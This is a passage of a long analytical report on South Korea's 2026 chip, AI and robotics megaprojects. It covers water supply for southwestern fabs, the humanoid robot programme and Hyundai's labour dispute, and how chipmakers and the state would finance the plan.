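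These figures apply when the reservoirs are reasonably full. In 2022 and 2023 Gwangju and South Jeolla came close to rationing water for residents, and by March 2023 part of the Dongbok reservoir's bed was dry. The two basins together form the smallest of Korea's four main river regions, at about 16,000 square kilometres. A national water plan for 2021 to 2030 projects a shortage of 78.4 million tons there in a once-in-50-years drought. The fabs would use 237 million tons a year, about three times that shortage.

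A higher dam helps only if enough rain falls to fill it. Dongbok also lies upstream of Juam, so some of the water it holds back would otherwise have flowed into Juam's reservoir. In a dry year, part of the ministry's 300,000 tons could therefore be water taken from Juam rather than additional supply.

In September the National Assembly Research Service, which advises lawmakers, questioned whether the dams could supply the complex reliably. It also told the government to settle the conflict over water between the Yeongsan and Seomjin basins, Segye Ilbo reported. Gwangju is in the Yeongsan basin, but 450,000 of the 650,000 tons are to come from the Dongbok, Juam and Boseong River dams in the Seomjin basin, so people downstream on the Seomjin would give up water for factories in another basin.

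손 (2026) points out in *1년 만에 뒤바뀐 '물 부족' 진단…대책 없는 메가 프로젝트의 위험한 용수계획* that until the year before, the ministry had warned of extreme drought and water shortages while promoting 14 new dams. Its two positions could both be right if the dams hold enough water for most years but too little for the driest ones, when fabs would still need it.

The Korea Federation for Environmental Movement says the plan doesn't explain who would decide how to share water in a shortage, or how residents and farmers would take part. An industry official told Nam that nobody can put factories first when people lack drinking water. The chipmakers need to know clearly how shortages would be handled before they commit 800 trillion won. A rule that cut their supply first would be easier to defend locally, but they would then need a second source of water.

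### Reused sewage and seawater

Treated sewage is the most promising second source, because a city keeps producing it during a drought. The government is considering a plant at Gwangju's No. 1 sewage works that would supply 300,000 tons a day, as much as the extra water from Dongbok. SK Hynix already uses 29,400 tons of reused water a day in Cheongju, so the technology works, but Gwangju's plant would supply about ten times as much. Kim Seong-jun, a professor at Konkuk University, argues that Samsung and SK Hynix should help with the additional purification that chipmaking requires. The companies have good reason to help, because a day without water would cost them far more than the treatment.

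The government's June list does not include desalination. It takes roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours a ton, so supplying all 650,000 tons would need about 95 megawatts, or 1.5% of what the fabs would draw. The larger obstacles would be paying for the plant and a pipeline to Gwangju, and finding a place to discharge the leftover brine. Experts have also proposed storing water underground and using AI to manage it (Chiang, 2026, *South Korea's Gwangju chip hub faces looming water crunch*). Underground storage loses little water to evaporation, but operators have to fill it in wet years.

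These sources would become essential if the complex grew. Gwangju has talked of as many as nine fabs, which neither company has confirmed. Nine fabs would need 1.35 to 1.8 million tons of water a day, more than the 1.06 million the ministry says it can find from all the dams. They would also need about 14 gigawatts of electricity, more than twice the capacity of the Hanbit nuclear plant.

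## Robots and AI in factories

The government wants South Korea to lead the world in physical AI by 2030, but in June it gave no total for this part of the plan. The main project is a robot factory that Hyundai Motor Group plans to start building in 2028 at Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on the west coast. Hyundai is training its humanoid robots in the American state of Georgia.

### What the government promised

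The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, presented the robot programme on 29 June as a "3M strategy", according to *김정관 “AI로봇 기업 30곳 육성…휴머노이드 시장 점유율 20% 목표* (손, 2026). The three Ms are AI in manufacturing, mastery of the technology and mass production. Companies are to bring ten humanoids to market by 2028, each developed for a particular industry. The government wants more than 1,000 a year to go into workplaces. *새만금·대경권 양대 축으로 AI로봇 글로벌 3강으로 키운다* (류, 2026) also lists ten "data factories" to produce and test training data for ten industries, and a research programme for the parts in which Korea is weakest: hands, sensors and actuators (the motor units that move a robot's joints).

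The government wants Saemangeum to have a cluster of parts makers and a robot "foundry", a factory that also builds robots for other companies. Bae describes Hyundai's investment there as seed money. Daegu and North Gyeongsang, in the southeast, are to test industrial robots for carmaking, shipbuilding and electronics.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised a Korean foundation model for physical AI within three years, Herald Business reported. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on varied data and then adapt to many tasks. The ministry wants to use the Korean model to build separate models for individual industries.

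The government also plans to relax rules through regulatory sandboxes, which let companies run supervised tests that the law would otherwise forbid. Theresia calls the planned sandboxes unprecedented but doesn't name the rules they would relax. The requirement for a fence or sensors around an industrial robot is a likely candidate, because it makes little sense for a robot that walks between workstations.

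Some of this is older than the June plan. The science ministry announced a physical AI programme for cars, ships and other industries in March, according to *정부, 3대 기반기술 개발·메가 프로젝트로 'K-피지컬 AI' 확보* (박, 2026). Hyundai signed its agreement for Saemangeum in February.

### Why robots get so little of the money

Samil PwC's breakdown of the government's figures has no line for robots. The clearest public sum is 3.1 trillion won for physical AI in September's budget plan. If the government spent that much every year from 2027 to 2030, the total would be 12.4 trillion won, about 6% of the cost of one southwestern fab.

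Hyundai has pledged about 9 trillion won for Saemangeum, but only 0.4 trillion is for making robots and parts. The pledge also includes 5.8 trillion for a data centre, 1.3 trillion for solar power, 1 trillion for a hydrogen plant and 0.4 trillion for a hydrogen-powered town, according to *현대차그룹, 9조원 투자 '새만금 AI 밸리' 구축 속도* (최, 2026). The official total of 1,558 trillion won probably excludes Hyundai's pledge, because the southwestern part of that total consists of plans by SK, Samsung and Amkor.

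Two larger sums are sometimes linked to robots. 전자신문's *피지컬 AI 향한 '제조강국' 한국의 로봇 승부수* (2026), a newspaper column, mentions Samsung's new robot organisation together with an investment plan of about 60 trillion won. That matches Samsung's whole plan for Yeongnam, which includes batteries, ships and packaging substrates, so robots would probably get only a small part. Hyundai's 42 trillion won for Yeongnam is mainly for cars, judging by Lee's briefing from Pusan National University.

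A robot plant costs less than a chip fab mainly because it assembles parts, while a fab needs hundreds of very expensive machines. Hyundai plans to make 30,000 robots a year at Saemangeum (吳, 2026, *現代汽車集團斥資9兆 新萬金建機器人AI氫能中心*). The investment is about 13 million won per robot of annual capacity, and 500 such plants would cost as much as one southwestern fab. Much of the cost of physical AI is computing, which is why Hyundai's data centre will cost 14 times as much as its robot cluster.

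The deployment target is also cheap to meet, though making the robots useful is harder. If a robot cost 100 million won, a thousand of them would cost 100 billion won a year, or 3% of the physical AI budget.

### How a robot learns a factory job

An ordinary robot arm repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. A robot model instead chooses each movement from camera images and an instruction, so it can cope when a part lies in a different place. Developers usually train one roughly like this:

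1. They start with a model that has already learned from text, pictures and video. It can recognise a bracket and understand an instruction to put it in the third tray.
2. They collect demonstrations. A person steers the robot remotely, or does the job by hand while wearing cameras and sensor gloves. The system records the images, the forces and every movement.
3. They train the model to predict the demonstrator's next movement. The robot can then copy the job, but a small mistake may put it in a position that nobody demonstrated, where it is likely to make a bigger one.
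4. They let it practise in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the factory. Thousands of copies try the job at once, and training reinforces whatever works. Engineers vary the lighting, friction and position of the parts so that the model doesn't depend on one exact arrangement.
5. They try the model on a real robot. When it fails, a person takes over, and the correction becomes new training data.

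The government wants to base its model on a "world model", which predicts what will happen after a given movement. A robot can use a world model to compare movements before making one, and developers can use it to generate training data. The predictions get less reliable the further ahead they go.

Bae Kyung-hoon said that at the current pace physical AI could need 100,000 years to reach the level of today's language models. The number probably comes from the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, who used it in 2025 for the time a person would need to read a large language model's training text. It is more useful as a measure of how much robot data is missing than as a forecast. If Korea added 1,000 robots a year and all of them recorded data day and night, they would collect about 4,500 years of data in three years and 100,000 years of data in about 14.

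Robots gain practice much faster in simulation. Ten thousand simulated robots running at ten times normal speed would gain 100,000 years of practice in a year. But a robot learns less from an hour in simulation than from an hour in a factory, especially about cables, rubber seals and other soft parts that are hard to simulate accurately.

According to *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 내년 착공…9조원 투자 속도* (송, 2026), Hyundai plans to use digital twins at the Saemangeum data centre, due to open in early 2030, to train its robots in difficult movements. The government's model is due by mid-2029, so its developers will have to train it elsewhere, possibly at the National AI Computing Center in Haenam, which is due in 2028.

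### The data in Korea's factories

South Korea has one of the world's highest ratios of industrial robots to factory workers, though it makes relatively few robots and key parts itself. The government thinks the country's factories give it an advantage because developers can collect data from carmaking, shipbuilding and electronics in one small country. Samil PwC adds that competitors may be able to get the same AI models but can't easily copy a factory's production data.

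This seems right about testing, since a robot maker near a shipyard can watch its product fail and fix it quickly. It is less convincing about the data that factories already have.

 Most of that data comes from machines that repeat fixed movements, whereas a humanoid needs records of how people handle parts.

Hyundai opened a new electric-car plant in Ulsan on 3 December 2026. It uses 546 robots to assemble car bodies, according to 권 (2026), in *현대차 울산EV공장 로봇이 차체 나르고 AI가 흠집 잡는다*. A reporter for the news site iNews24 saw camera-guided robot arms fit roof linings while automated carts delivered parts. People still fitted the door trims and emblems, inspected the finished cars and made repairs. Hyundai would have to record its own workers doing those jobs to teach them to a humanoid robot.

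A 2022 Korean law gives whoever invests in producing industrial data the right to use and profit from it. A carmaker therefore largely controls the data from its own production lines, unless it has agreed otherwise with a supplier. Privacy law also applies to recordings of workers.

Neither Hyundai nor Samsung seems to have publicly agreed to share its data with the government's data factories. Hyundai has good reasons not to, since it wants the Saemangeum centre to help it develop key technology in-house, and shared data would also help its rivals. The data factories may have to rely on smaller manufacturers and state-funded demonstrations. Companies could also train copies of a common model on their own premises and share only the changes, but this is more complicated, and the changes can still reveal something about the data.

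### Targets and the starting point

Several of the targets lack a date or a measure. The last column of the table suggests how to check them.

| Target | Date | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Korean foundation model | Mid-2029 | It runs robots from several makers in working factories |
| More than 1,000 robots a year in workplaces | Yearly | Robots in regular use, leaving out demonstrations |
| Top three in AI robots | 2030 | Yearly humanoid sales by the maker's home country |
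| First in physical AI | 2030 | No accepted ranking exists |
| Humanoid market share from 1% to 20% | Not stated | Share of all humanoids sold in a year |
| Manufacturing productivity from sixth to first | Not stated | Manufacturing output per hour worked |

It is unclear whether all 1,000 robots are humanoids. 류 describes them that way, but Samil PwC's map labels them "AI robots", which could include robotic arms and carts.

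The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025, the latest full year counted. China's AgiBot shipped more than 5,000 and Unitree more than 4,000, while the American companies Tesla and Figure shipped about 150 each. A Korean share of 1% would be about 130 robots. On these figures, Korea could reach the top three, behind China and the United States, by shipping a few hundred robots a year, though its share would be far below 20%.

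Samil PwC cites a forecast that the humanoid robot market will grow by about 39% a year in revenue. If shipments grew at the same rate, they would reach about 68,000 in 2030. A 20% share would be nearly 14,000 robots, about a hundred times the estimated Korean total for 2025. The government's 1,000 robots would be about 1.5% of the 68,000. Shipments would grow faster than revenue if prices fell.

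Hyundai could supply that many robots, but some may be American. It owns Boston Dynamics, the American company that develops the Atlas humanoid, and plans a US factory that could make up to 30,000 robots a year. If the government counts these as Korean, it could reach 20% with robots that Americans designed and built. The government would then need a separate figure for production in Korea to show whether Saemangeum had succeeded.

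### Atlas and Rainbow Robotics

Hyundai's training centre for its Atlas robots stands beside its car plant in Georgia. It began pilot operations in June 2026 and opened fully on 22 September, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). The robots are learning to prepare materials and sort car parts into the order the assembly line needs them. Hyundai plans to make the centre about ten times larger, starting in 2027, and to put about 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide over the next few years.

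The first Atlas robots are to start work at the Georgia plant in 2028. Boston Dynamics aims to have Atlas assembling parts by 2030, so until then it would mostly sort and carry them. Hyundai doesn't seem to have published any results from the Atlas pilot. The most useful figures would be how many parts Atlas sorts in an hour and how often a person has to step in.

Atlas may not use the Korean foundation model either. In January 2026 Boston Dynamics announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to develop AI models for the robot.

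Samsung became the largest shareholder in Rainbow Robotics at the end of 2024. Rainbow, which grew out of research at KAIST, makes robot arms and humanoids. Like Hyundai, it doesn't appear to have published factory trial results that would allow a comparison with Chinese robots.

### Saemangeum in late 2026

Hyundai's site covers 1.12 square kilometres. *엔비디아 품은 현대차 '새만금 AI'···'피지컬 AI' 거점 기대* (양, 2026) reported that the government had been lifting restrictions on the area and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed by June to cooperate on Hyundai's project. In September Hyundai set up a company to build the first 200 megawatts of solar power. On 30 October it opened a local office, and five companies in the group confirmed they would invest in the data centre.

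The data centre is furthest along. Hyundai was applying for the building permit in October and plans to start construction in March 2027. It wants to install 50,000 GPUs in stages. The targets are to start the robot cluster in 2028 and complete the main facilities in 2029, according to 임 (2026), *현대차그룹, 새만금사무소 개소…9조 대형 프로젝트 본궤도*.

On that schedule, the robot factory would have about a year to increase production before the end of 2030, and a one-year delay would use up that time. The government's 2030 targets therefore depend more on robots from other factories than on those from Saemangeum.

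### Chinese robots and imported parts

Kim Jung-kwan acknowledged in June that China already had regional systems for mass-producing humanoids, and said Korea had to hurry. *휴머노이드, 다음 질서를 짜는 손* (김, 2026) describes a February demonstration in which 200 AgiBot humanoids repeated the same movements for an hour. This tested their balance and batteries more than their ability to do useful work, but it showed that the company could build and run them in large numbers.

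The government plans to start mass production quickly instead of waiting for a technically perfect robot, and to create early demand through public purchases. At a National Assembly forum on 21 October, Hyundai and Rainbow Robotics warned that Chinese robots could take over the Korean market and called for public-sector demand and state leadership, the Electronic Times reported. Nearly four months after the June briefing, public orders were evidently still too small to reassure them.

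Korean makers would find it hard to compete on price, but factory owners also care about reliability. Suppose a Chinese humanoid costs 50 million won, a Korean one costs 150 million, and both last five years. The Korean robot then costs 20 million won more per year, a fifth of the salary of an engineer who earns 100 million. It would be the better buy if its reliability saved more than a fifth of an engineer's time. Rushing an immature robot into production could lose that advantage in reliability, although early use would also produce the data needed to improve the robot.

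Parts are another weakness. Shortly before the announcement, people in the industry were asking for a larger budget for AI in manufacturing and more support for suppliers, according to *김정관 장관표 'M.AX' 시험대…'예산 확대·소부장 육성'에 달렸다* (김, 2026). The government is funding research on actuators, hands and sensors, and is counting on the Saemangeum cluster, where Hyundai wants to help car-parts suppliers move into robotics. That shift is plausible for actuators because car suppliers already make motors and gears, but the motors need strong magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply.

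### The dispute with Hyundai's union

In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's union said no robot could enter a plant without its agreement. President Lee responded that workers could not stop the technology and would have to adapt. By June, the union was preparing to strike for job protections, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026).

The strikes began in July and lasted 60 hours in total, including the union's first full-day strike in ten years. Industry sources estimated that Hyundai lost production of 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Pay and the retirement age were also in dispute, so the disagreement over robots was only partly responsible for these losses.

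Hyundai and its union reached a tentative deal on 25 August, and union members were due to vote on it on 31 August. Hyundai agreed to keep the union informed about new technology and to add 500 technical workers at its Korean plants over two years (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*). Management said it needed robots to stay competitive, and the company said the union accepted this. The reported terms do not give the union a veto over robots or limit their number.

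Hyundai and the union were also considering fixed monthly pay for production workers, according to *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (Lee, 2026). Many of these workers earn a good part of their income from overtime and night shifts, which robots could take over. Fixed pay would protect that income, though experts warned that it could weaken the link between pay and productivity.

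Starting in Georgia lets Hyundai test Atlas without first settling the matter in Korea. But the robots will learn from an American factory, while the government is counting on data from Korean ones. Hyundai's most skilled workers in Ulsan would be among the best people to demonstrate difficult jobs, but they have little reason to help unless the company can assure them they won't be training their replacements.

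## Paying for the plan

Samsung and SK Hynix can afford everything they have promised to build in South Korea if their profits stay at the level of autumn 2026. If its profits halved, Samsung would have nothing left for its shareholders. The data centres are harder to pay for because most of the companies behind them earn far less than the chipmakers. The state has a large tax windfall to spend, but much of it comes from Samsung and SK Hynix.

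### Profits against planned spending

Samsung Electronics made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, nearly nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Chips earned 106.5 trillion of that. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, or 80% of its sales, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Together they earned about 191 trillion won in three months, more than they planned to invest in the whole year. Samsung budgeted 84.4 trillion won for investment in 2026, according to 鲍 (2026) in *三星电子Q3营收再创新高，季度营业利润首次破百万亿韩元*. S&P Global (2026) puts SK Hynix's budget in the high 40 trillions.

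The June plans call for about twice as much. Samsung's plan to 2040 averages 163 trillion won a year, and Chey Tae-won promised more than 100 trillion a year for SK. The table compares these sums with annual operating profit at the third-quarter rate, after 25% tax. Net profit is a poorer guide because it includes items outside the main business. SK hynix (2026) reported net profit of 39.8 trillion won for the third quarter, down from an average of about 67 trillion in the previous two.

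| Trillion won a year, rounded | Samsung | SK Hynix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 430 | 333 | 763 |
| After tax | 322 | 250 | 572 |
| Planned spending in Korea | 163 | 100 | 263 |
| Left over | 159 | 150 | 309 |
| Left over if profits halve | −2 | 25 | 23 |
| Left over if profits fall by three-quarters | −83 | −38 | −120 |

The example overstates what SK Hynix has to spend, since some of SK's 100 trillion won is for other businesses. It also understates the cash available, because depreciation lowers reported profit but uses no cash. But it leaves out dividends and factories abroad, such as Samsung's in Texas, which also use cash.

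Profits could halve without an extreme slump. SK Hynix's costs are about 20% of its sales, so a 40% fall in prices would halve its profit if it sold the same amount. A 60% fall would cut profit by three-quarters. If prices returned to their autumn 2025 level, roughly 78% lower, the company would make almost no profit.

Samsung and SK Hynix could get through a fairly long slump on their savings. SK Hynix had 114.5 trillion won in cash and only 15.8 trillion in debt at the end of September, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). The two companies together held about 329 trillion in early November, so Samsung had roughly 215 trillion. If profits fell by three-quarters, that cash would cover the shortfall for nearly three years. A slump is therefore more likely to stop the fabs because they look unprofitable, as at Pyeongtaek in 2024, than because the companies run out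 of money.

Timing is the harder problem. The profits are coming in now, but most of the spending in the southwest would start in 2028 or later, so a lot depends on how much profit the companies keep. Nam reports that SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, with at least 30 trillion in dividends and more than 60 trillion in buybacks. The total is about half the cost of a southwestern fab. Samsung plans a dividend of 30 trillion won for the third quarter and will announce its wider policy at the end of January.

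### Customers, lenders and shareholders

SK Hynix's customers are already sharing some of the risk. By October the company had long-term contracts with 14 of them, covering more than half its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Kim (2026) reports in *SK Hynix Secures Demand Visibility Through Five-Year Long-Term Supply Contract* that the contracts usually run for five years and include purchase commitments and deposits. They also set a price range, according to 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. A range implies a minimum as well as a maximum, so these contracts should protect the company better than the price ceilings TrendForce described.

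The improvement depends on the minimum price and the size of the deposits, neither of which SK Hynix seems to have published. The company also has to deliver chips later in return for the deposits. The current contracts help pay for Yongin and Cheongju, but they end too early to guarantee much funding for the southwest. SK Hynix is discussing longer terms with some customers, which would matter more for Gwangju.

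Borrowing would be easy now. If SK Hynix borrowed 100 trillion won at 5%, the interest would be 5 trillion won a year, or 1.5% of its current annualized operating profit. That interest would be much harder to pay in a year like 2023, when the company lost money, and lenders would then charge higher rates on new loans.

A Nasdaq listing gives SK Hynix access to American investors, but it raises cash only if the company sells new shares or shares it already holds. Selling shares to pay for fabs makes little sense while SK Hynix is spending more than 60 trillion won buying back its own. It could be useful if profits fell and the share price held up, though the two tend to fall together.

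South Korea's holding-company rules also prevent SK Hynix from setting up a company with outside investors to build a fab. SK Hynix sits two levels below the group's holding company, SK Inc., and the law requires a company at that level to own 100% of any Korean subsidiary. In December 2025 the government proposed lowering the requirement to 50% for investments in strategic industries. It is unclear whether the change had taken effect by December 2026.

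Under the proposal, SK Hynix and outside investors would set up a company that borrows money, builds the fab and leases it to SK Hynix. If debt covered 60% of a 200 trillion won fab and SK Hynix put up half of the rest, it would need 40 trillion won at the start instead of 200 trillion. But it would owe rent every year, including years when memory sells at a loss. The rule is meant to stop the families that control Korean conglomerates from running many companies with little of their own money, so an exception for one group is bound to be contentious. The case for an exception was also stronger in 2025, before SK Hynix's cash exceeded its debts by almost 100 trillion won.

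### Money for the data centres

Judging by the government's figures, SK's first 5 gigawatts of data centres would cost about 360 trillion won, while SK Telecom normally earns less than 2 trillion won a year. SK Hynix could afford much more, but it can't simply hand its profits to a sister company, because outsiders own most of its shares. The ordinary way to move money up to the group is through dividends. SK Square, which holds the group's stake of about a fifth in SK Hynix, would get about 6 trillion won from a 30 trillion won dividend, enough to pay for some 80 megawatts at 72 trillion won per gigawatt.

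So most of the money has to come from outside. The usual method is to put each data centre in a separate company, which borrows against the rent a tenant has agreed to pay. If lenders covered 70% of SK's first phase, SK and its partners would still have to find 108 trillion won. Before lending close to that much, lenders would want a long lease from a tenant they trust, and so far only Ulsan's first stage clearly has one. Naver, backed by Nvidia and Brookfield, has gone furthest in finding partners.

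This makes the data centres the weakest part of the financing, although the fabs cost more.

### The $950 billion partnership

On 24 July, Kim Yong-beom announced in San Francisco that Korean and global technology companies had agreed to pursue joint projects, including a semiconductor partnership worth $950 billion. Nguyen does not say who signed it, how many years it covers or whether it obliges anyone to buy anything. The heads of Nvidia, Broadcom, OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung and SK attended the summit, but their attendance doesn't show that they signed. Without published terms, the $950 billion is better treated as a statement of intent than as a total of firm orders.

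The $950 billion more probably refers to chip sales than to foreign investment in the Three Mega Projects. Samsung's memory business and SK Hynix together sold 245 trillion won of products in the third quarter, a rate of about $740 billion a year. Spread over five years, $950 billion would be about a quarter of that annual rate. The sum is easy to mistake for investment because it is worth about 1,260 to 1,470 trillion won at 2026 exchange rates, not far below the official total.

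Five days after the announcement, SK Hynix disclosed that it had signed long-term contracts with more than ten customers. If the $950 billion includes those contracts, part of it is binding, but it also overlaps with the profits in the table above, so the companies can't count that money twice.

### What the state pays

The state's chip research programme, at about 2 trillion won a year, is much smaller than the companies' own research spending. Samsung spent 14.4 trillion won on research and development in the third quarter alone, or about 2 trillion won every two weeks. The state programme could still matter a good deal to universities and small chip designers. Financial News reported in July that the industry ministry had also promised 1 trillion won for chips that run AI inside devices.

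Tax credits are probably worth far more. Since 2025, large companies have been able to deduct 20% of their spending on chipmaking equipment from their tax bills. If equipment makes up three-quarters of the 800 trillion won for the southwestern fabs, the credits would come to about 120 trillion won, four times the research programme. The current credit expires at the end of 2029, before most of that equipment would arrive, so the estimate assumes the National Assembly renews it. Press coverage rarely includes this cost, because it appears in the budget as tax the state doesn't collect.

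| State support | Trillion won | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Research on next-generation chips | More than 30 | 15 years |
| Tax credits for the southwestern fabs (estimate) | 120 | As the companies install equipment |
| National Growth Fund, direct and indirect investment | More than 50 | Five years |
| Special account for chips | 2.6 | 2027 |
| Physical AI demonstrations | 2.6 | 2027 |
| Korean AI models, including 10,000 GPUs | 4.7 | 2027 |
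| Future Response Fund, growth account | 13.7 | 2027 |

The rows can't be added into a total because the growth account may pay for some of the other 2027 items, and the National Growth Fund includes private money and supports many industries. The special account, the demonstrations and the AI models come from the September budget proposal, according to 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안]총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*. Together they make up 1.2% of the proposed budget, although the government listed the Three Mega Projects and AI first among its five priorities.

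Under the National Growth Fund, private managers will invest 35 trillion won through 20 kinds of smaller funds, and another 15 trillion won will go to direct stakes in projects that need large, long-term investment (Financial Services Commission, *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years*, 2026). Smaller companies can also get low-interest loans. In April the fund added Hyundai's Saemangeum project, energy infrastructure and Korean AI models to the projects it supports. The fund suits suppliers and data-centre companies better than Samsung, which could cover the full 50 trillion won with two months of after-tax profit.

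Electricity and water works will add to these costs, and electricity bills, rather than the budget, will cover much of the cost of the power lines.

### The Future Response Fund

The largest pool of public money is the new Future Response Fund. Presidential chief of staff Kang Hoon-sik announced it on 5 July and said the country should not "squander" the extra tax revenue from the chip boom, according to Connor's *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom* (2026). The National Assembly passed the law creating the fund on 2 December by 158 votes to 95, with 9 abstentions, as 이데일리's *[속보]미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026) reported. The fund is to start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won. In August officials had expected at least 100 trillion.

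The Future Fund draws on two kinds of revenue (The Korea Herald, *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr*, 2026). "Windfall revenue" is tax receipts above their long-term trend, which the government calculates from the past ten years. The government expects 158.5 trillion won of this in 2027. "Excess revenue" is what the state collects beyond its forecast for the year. The fund should receive about 39.2 trillion won of that from 2026, and a few trillion from other public accounts.

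Only a small part will go to the megaprojects. 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, gives the programme spending for 2027:

- Growth industries: 13.7 trillion won.
- Regions: 9.8 trillion.
- Education and talent: 9.0 trillion.
- Young people: 6.4 trillion.

Another 129.2 trillion won goes into reserve. The remaining 33 trillion won or so appears to replace borrowing and support other parts of the budget. Lawmakers also used the fund to pay for a net 4.1 trillion won they added to the budget, including childcare and allowances for veterans. These costs recur every year regardless of chip prices.

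The National Assembly Budget Office expects windfall revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. This forecast could be correct even if the memory shortage lasts through 2030, as SK Hynix expects. Each boom year raises the ten-year trend, so tax revenue can stay high without producing a windfall.

If the fund received no more money after 2027, its reserve could pay for programmes at the 2027 level for another 3.3 years, into early 2031. Any money received from 2028 onward would extend that. The fund could therefore last through an ordinary slump if later governments left the reserve alone, but they may not. There are already plans to give 5 trillion won of the reserve to the state housing fund.

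### Save the windfall, repay debt or spend it?

Some economists think the state should have used the windfall to borrow less. Hwang Seong-hyeon of Incheon National University objects that the government is building up a large reserve while its debt is still growing (박, 2026, *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충*). Kim Woo-cheol of the University of Seoul says the fund's new power to repay state bonds would make sense if the state had a surplus, but at present the state would be repaying debt with borrowed money.

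The figures partly support using the reserve to pay down government debt, which is expected to reach 1,509.5 trillion won in 2027, or 48.0% of GDP. Using the whole reserve would cut that to about 44% and, at an interest rate of 3%, save almost 4 trillion won a year. The fund would have to earn more than that to be the better use of the money, which probably means buying shares or other risky assets. Hong Woo-hyung of Dongguk University calls this investing borrowed money in stocks.

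But debt is already falling relative to the economy, from 51.6% of GDP in 2026. A reserve would also let the state spend in a slump, for example to finish a power line to Gwangju, without asking lawmakers to approve new bonds. The case for the fund is strongest if the government saves the money for a slump and weakest if it spends it on yearly allowances.

Schools and local governments have a different complaint, about changes to their own funding. Education offices have received a fixed 20.79% of domestic tax revenue, which would have given them about 33 trillion won of the 2027 windfall. The government is replacing that formula with one that reflects the falling number of pupils, and the fund's education account has 9 trillion won. *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (Jun, 2026) also describes changes to local government grants.

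The opposition People Power Party feared that ministers could spend the fund much as they liked. The final compromise lowered the share of each major spending item that the government can change without a vote. The limit fell from 30% to 20%, or 1 trillion won of a 5 trillion won item. The party also claimed credit for cutting deficit bonds by 5 trillion won and adding about 10 trillion won for local governments, according to 조 (2026), in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. The smaller Rebuilding Korea Party complained that the two large parties had settled the matter behind closed doors.

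### Public risk and dependence on two companies

The state can lose money on the plan while the companies keep most of the profit. It could lose money by building power lines and pipes too early, and also through the National Growth Fund, whose public money is subordinated in high-risk projects, meaning it absorbs losses first. If the state put 20 billion won into such a project and private investors put in 80 billion, the state would bear all of a 15 billion won loss.

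Defenders can answer that private investors would otherwise avoid such projects, and that the state gets its return through taxes. Samsung alone recorded 23.4 trillion won of income tax for the third quarter, nearly as much as the 15-year research programme. That argument is good only if, without public money, the companies would not have built the projects or would have built them abroad. SK Hynix is returning 100 trillion won to its shareholders, so a shortage of cash can't be the reason for helping it. The better reason is that the government wants the fabs in Gwangju, where they would be more trouble than in Yongin.

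The government could reduce its risk by charging the companies for the power and water capacity it reserves for them, whether or not they use it. A chipmaker committed to building would lose little by agreeing.

Dependence on Samsung and SK Hynix is harder to reduce. If SK Hynix pays tax at about the same rate as Samsung, the two companies would together pay roughly 170 trillion won a year at the third-quarter pace, slightly more than the whole windfall for 2027. If their profits halved, the state could lose around 85 trillion won a year, a tenth of its 2027 budget, and the companies would probably postpone fabs in the same years. Spending the windfall on more memory capacity therefore increases this risk, while the fund's reserve offsets some of it.

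Kim Yong-beom wrote in a Facebook post on 21 July that the state should organise the market, help it over the "thresholds it cannot overcome on its own", and then step back, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026). For example, hospitals wait for regulators, regulators wait for successful examples and companies wait for demand, so no one moves first. He warned that such a state can easily become one "that clings to specific companies". To prevent this, he wants it to stay open to newcomers, make companies compete on performance and avoid becoming the biggest customer.

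Kim was writing about AI services, where his argument works fairly well. The state can buy computing for a public chatbot from several companies and stop when private demand grows. The argument applies much less well to memory fabs. Only two Korean companies can build them, so there are no newcomers to let in, and a power line to Gwangju has no other customer of that size. The state could still withdraw tax credits and cheap finance, but Kim gave no date or test for doing so.

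## Finding workers and suppliers outside the capital region

Samsung and SK Hynix will need more than 23,000 skilled workers to run the four southwestern fabs, or about 5,750 per fab, according to *Chonnam National University positions itself as key partner* (Park, 2026). South Korea can probably train that many by the 2030s. But few graduates of the new courses in the southwest will be ready by 2030, and the companies can't open a fab staffed by beginners.

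### Builders, technicians and engineers

The construction firms Samsung C&T and SK ecoplant told the labour minister on 25 November how many people they expected to need for new fabs. 황 (2026), in *반도체팹 건설 인력난에 정부 지원 확대*, reports the meeting but gives no number. A rough estimate can be made from SK Hynix's Y1 fab in Yongin, where the building and cleanrooms cost 31 trillion won. If a fifth of that goes to wages and each worker earns 80 million won a year, the fab takes about 78,000 worker-years, or 19,000 people for four years.

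| | One fab | Four fabs | Length of job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders (estimate) | 19,000 | 78,000 if all go up at once | About four years |
| Technicians, if 60% of staff | 3,450 | 13,800 | Permanent |
| Engineers and others, if 40% of staff | 2,300 | 9,200 | Permanent |

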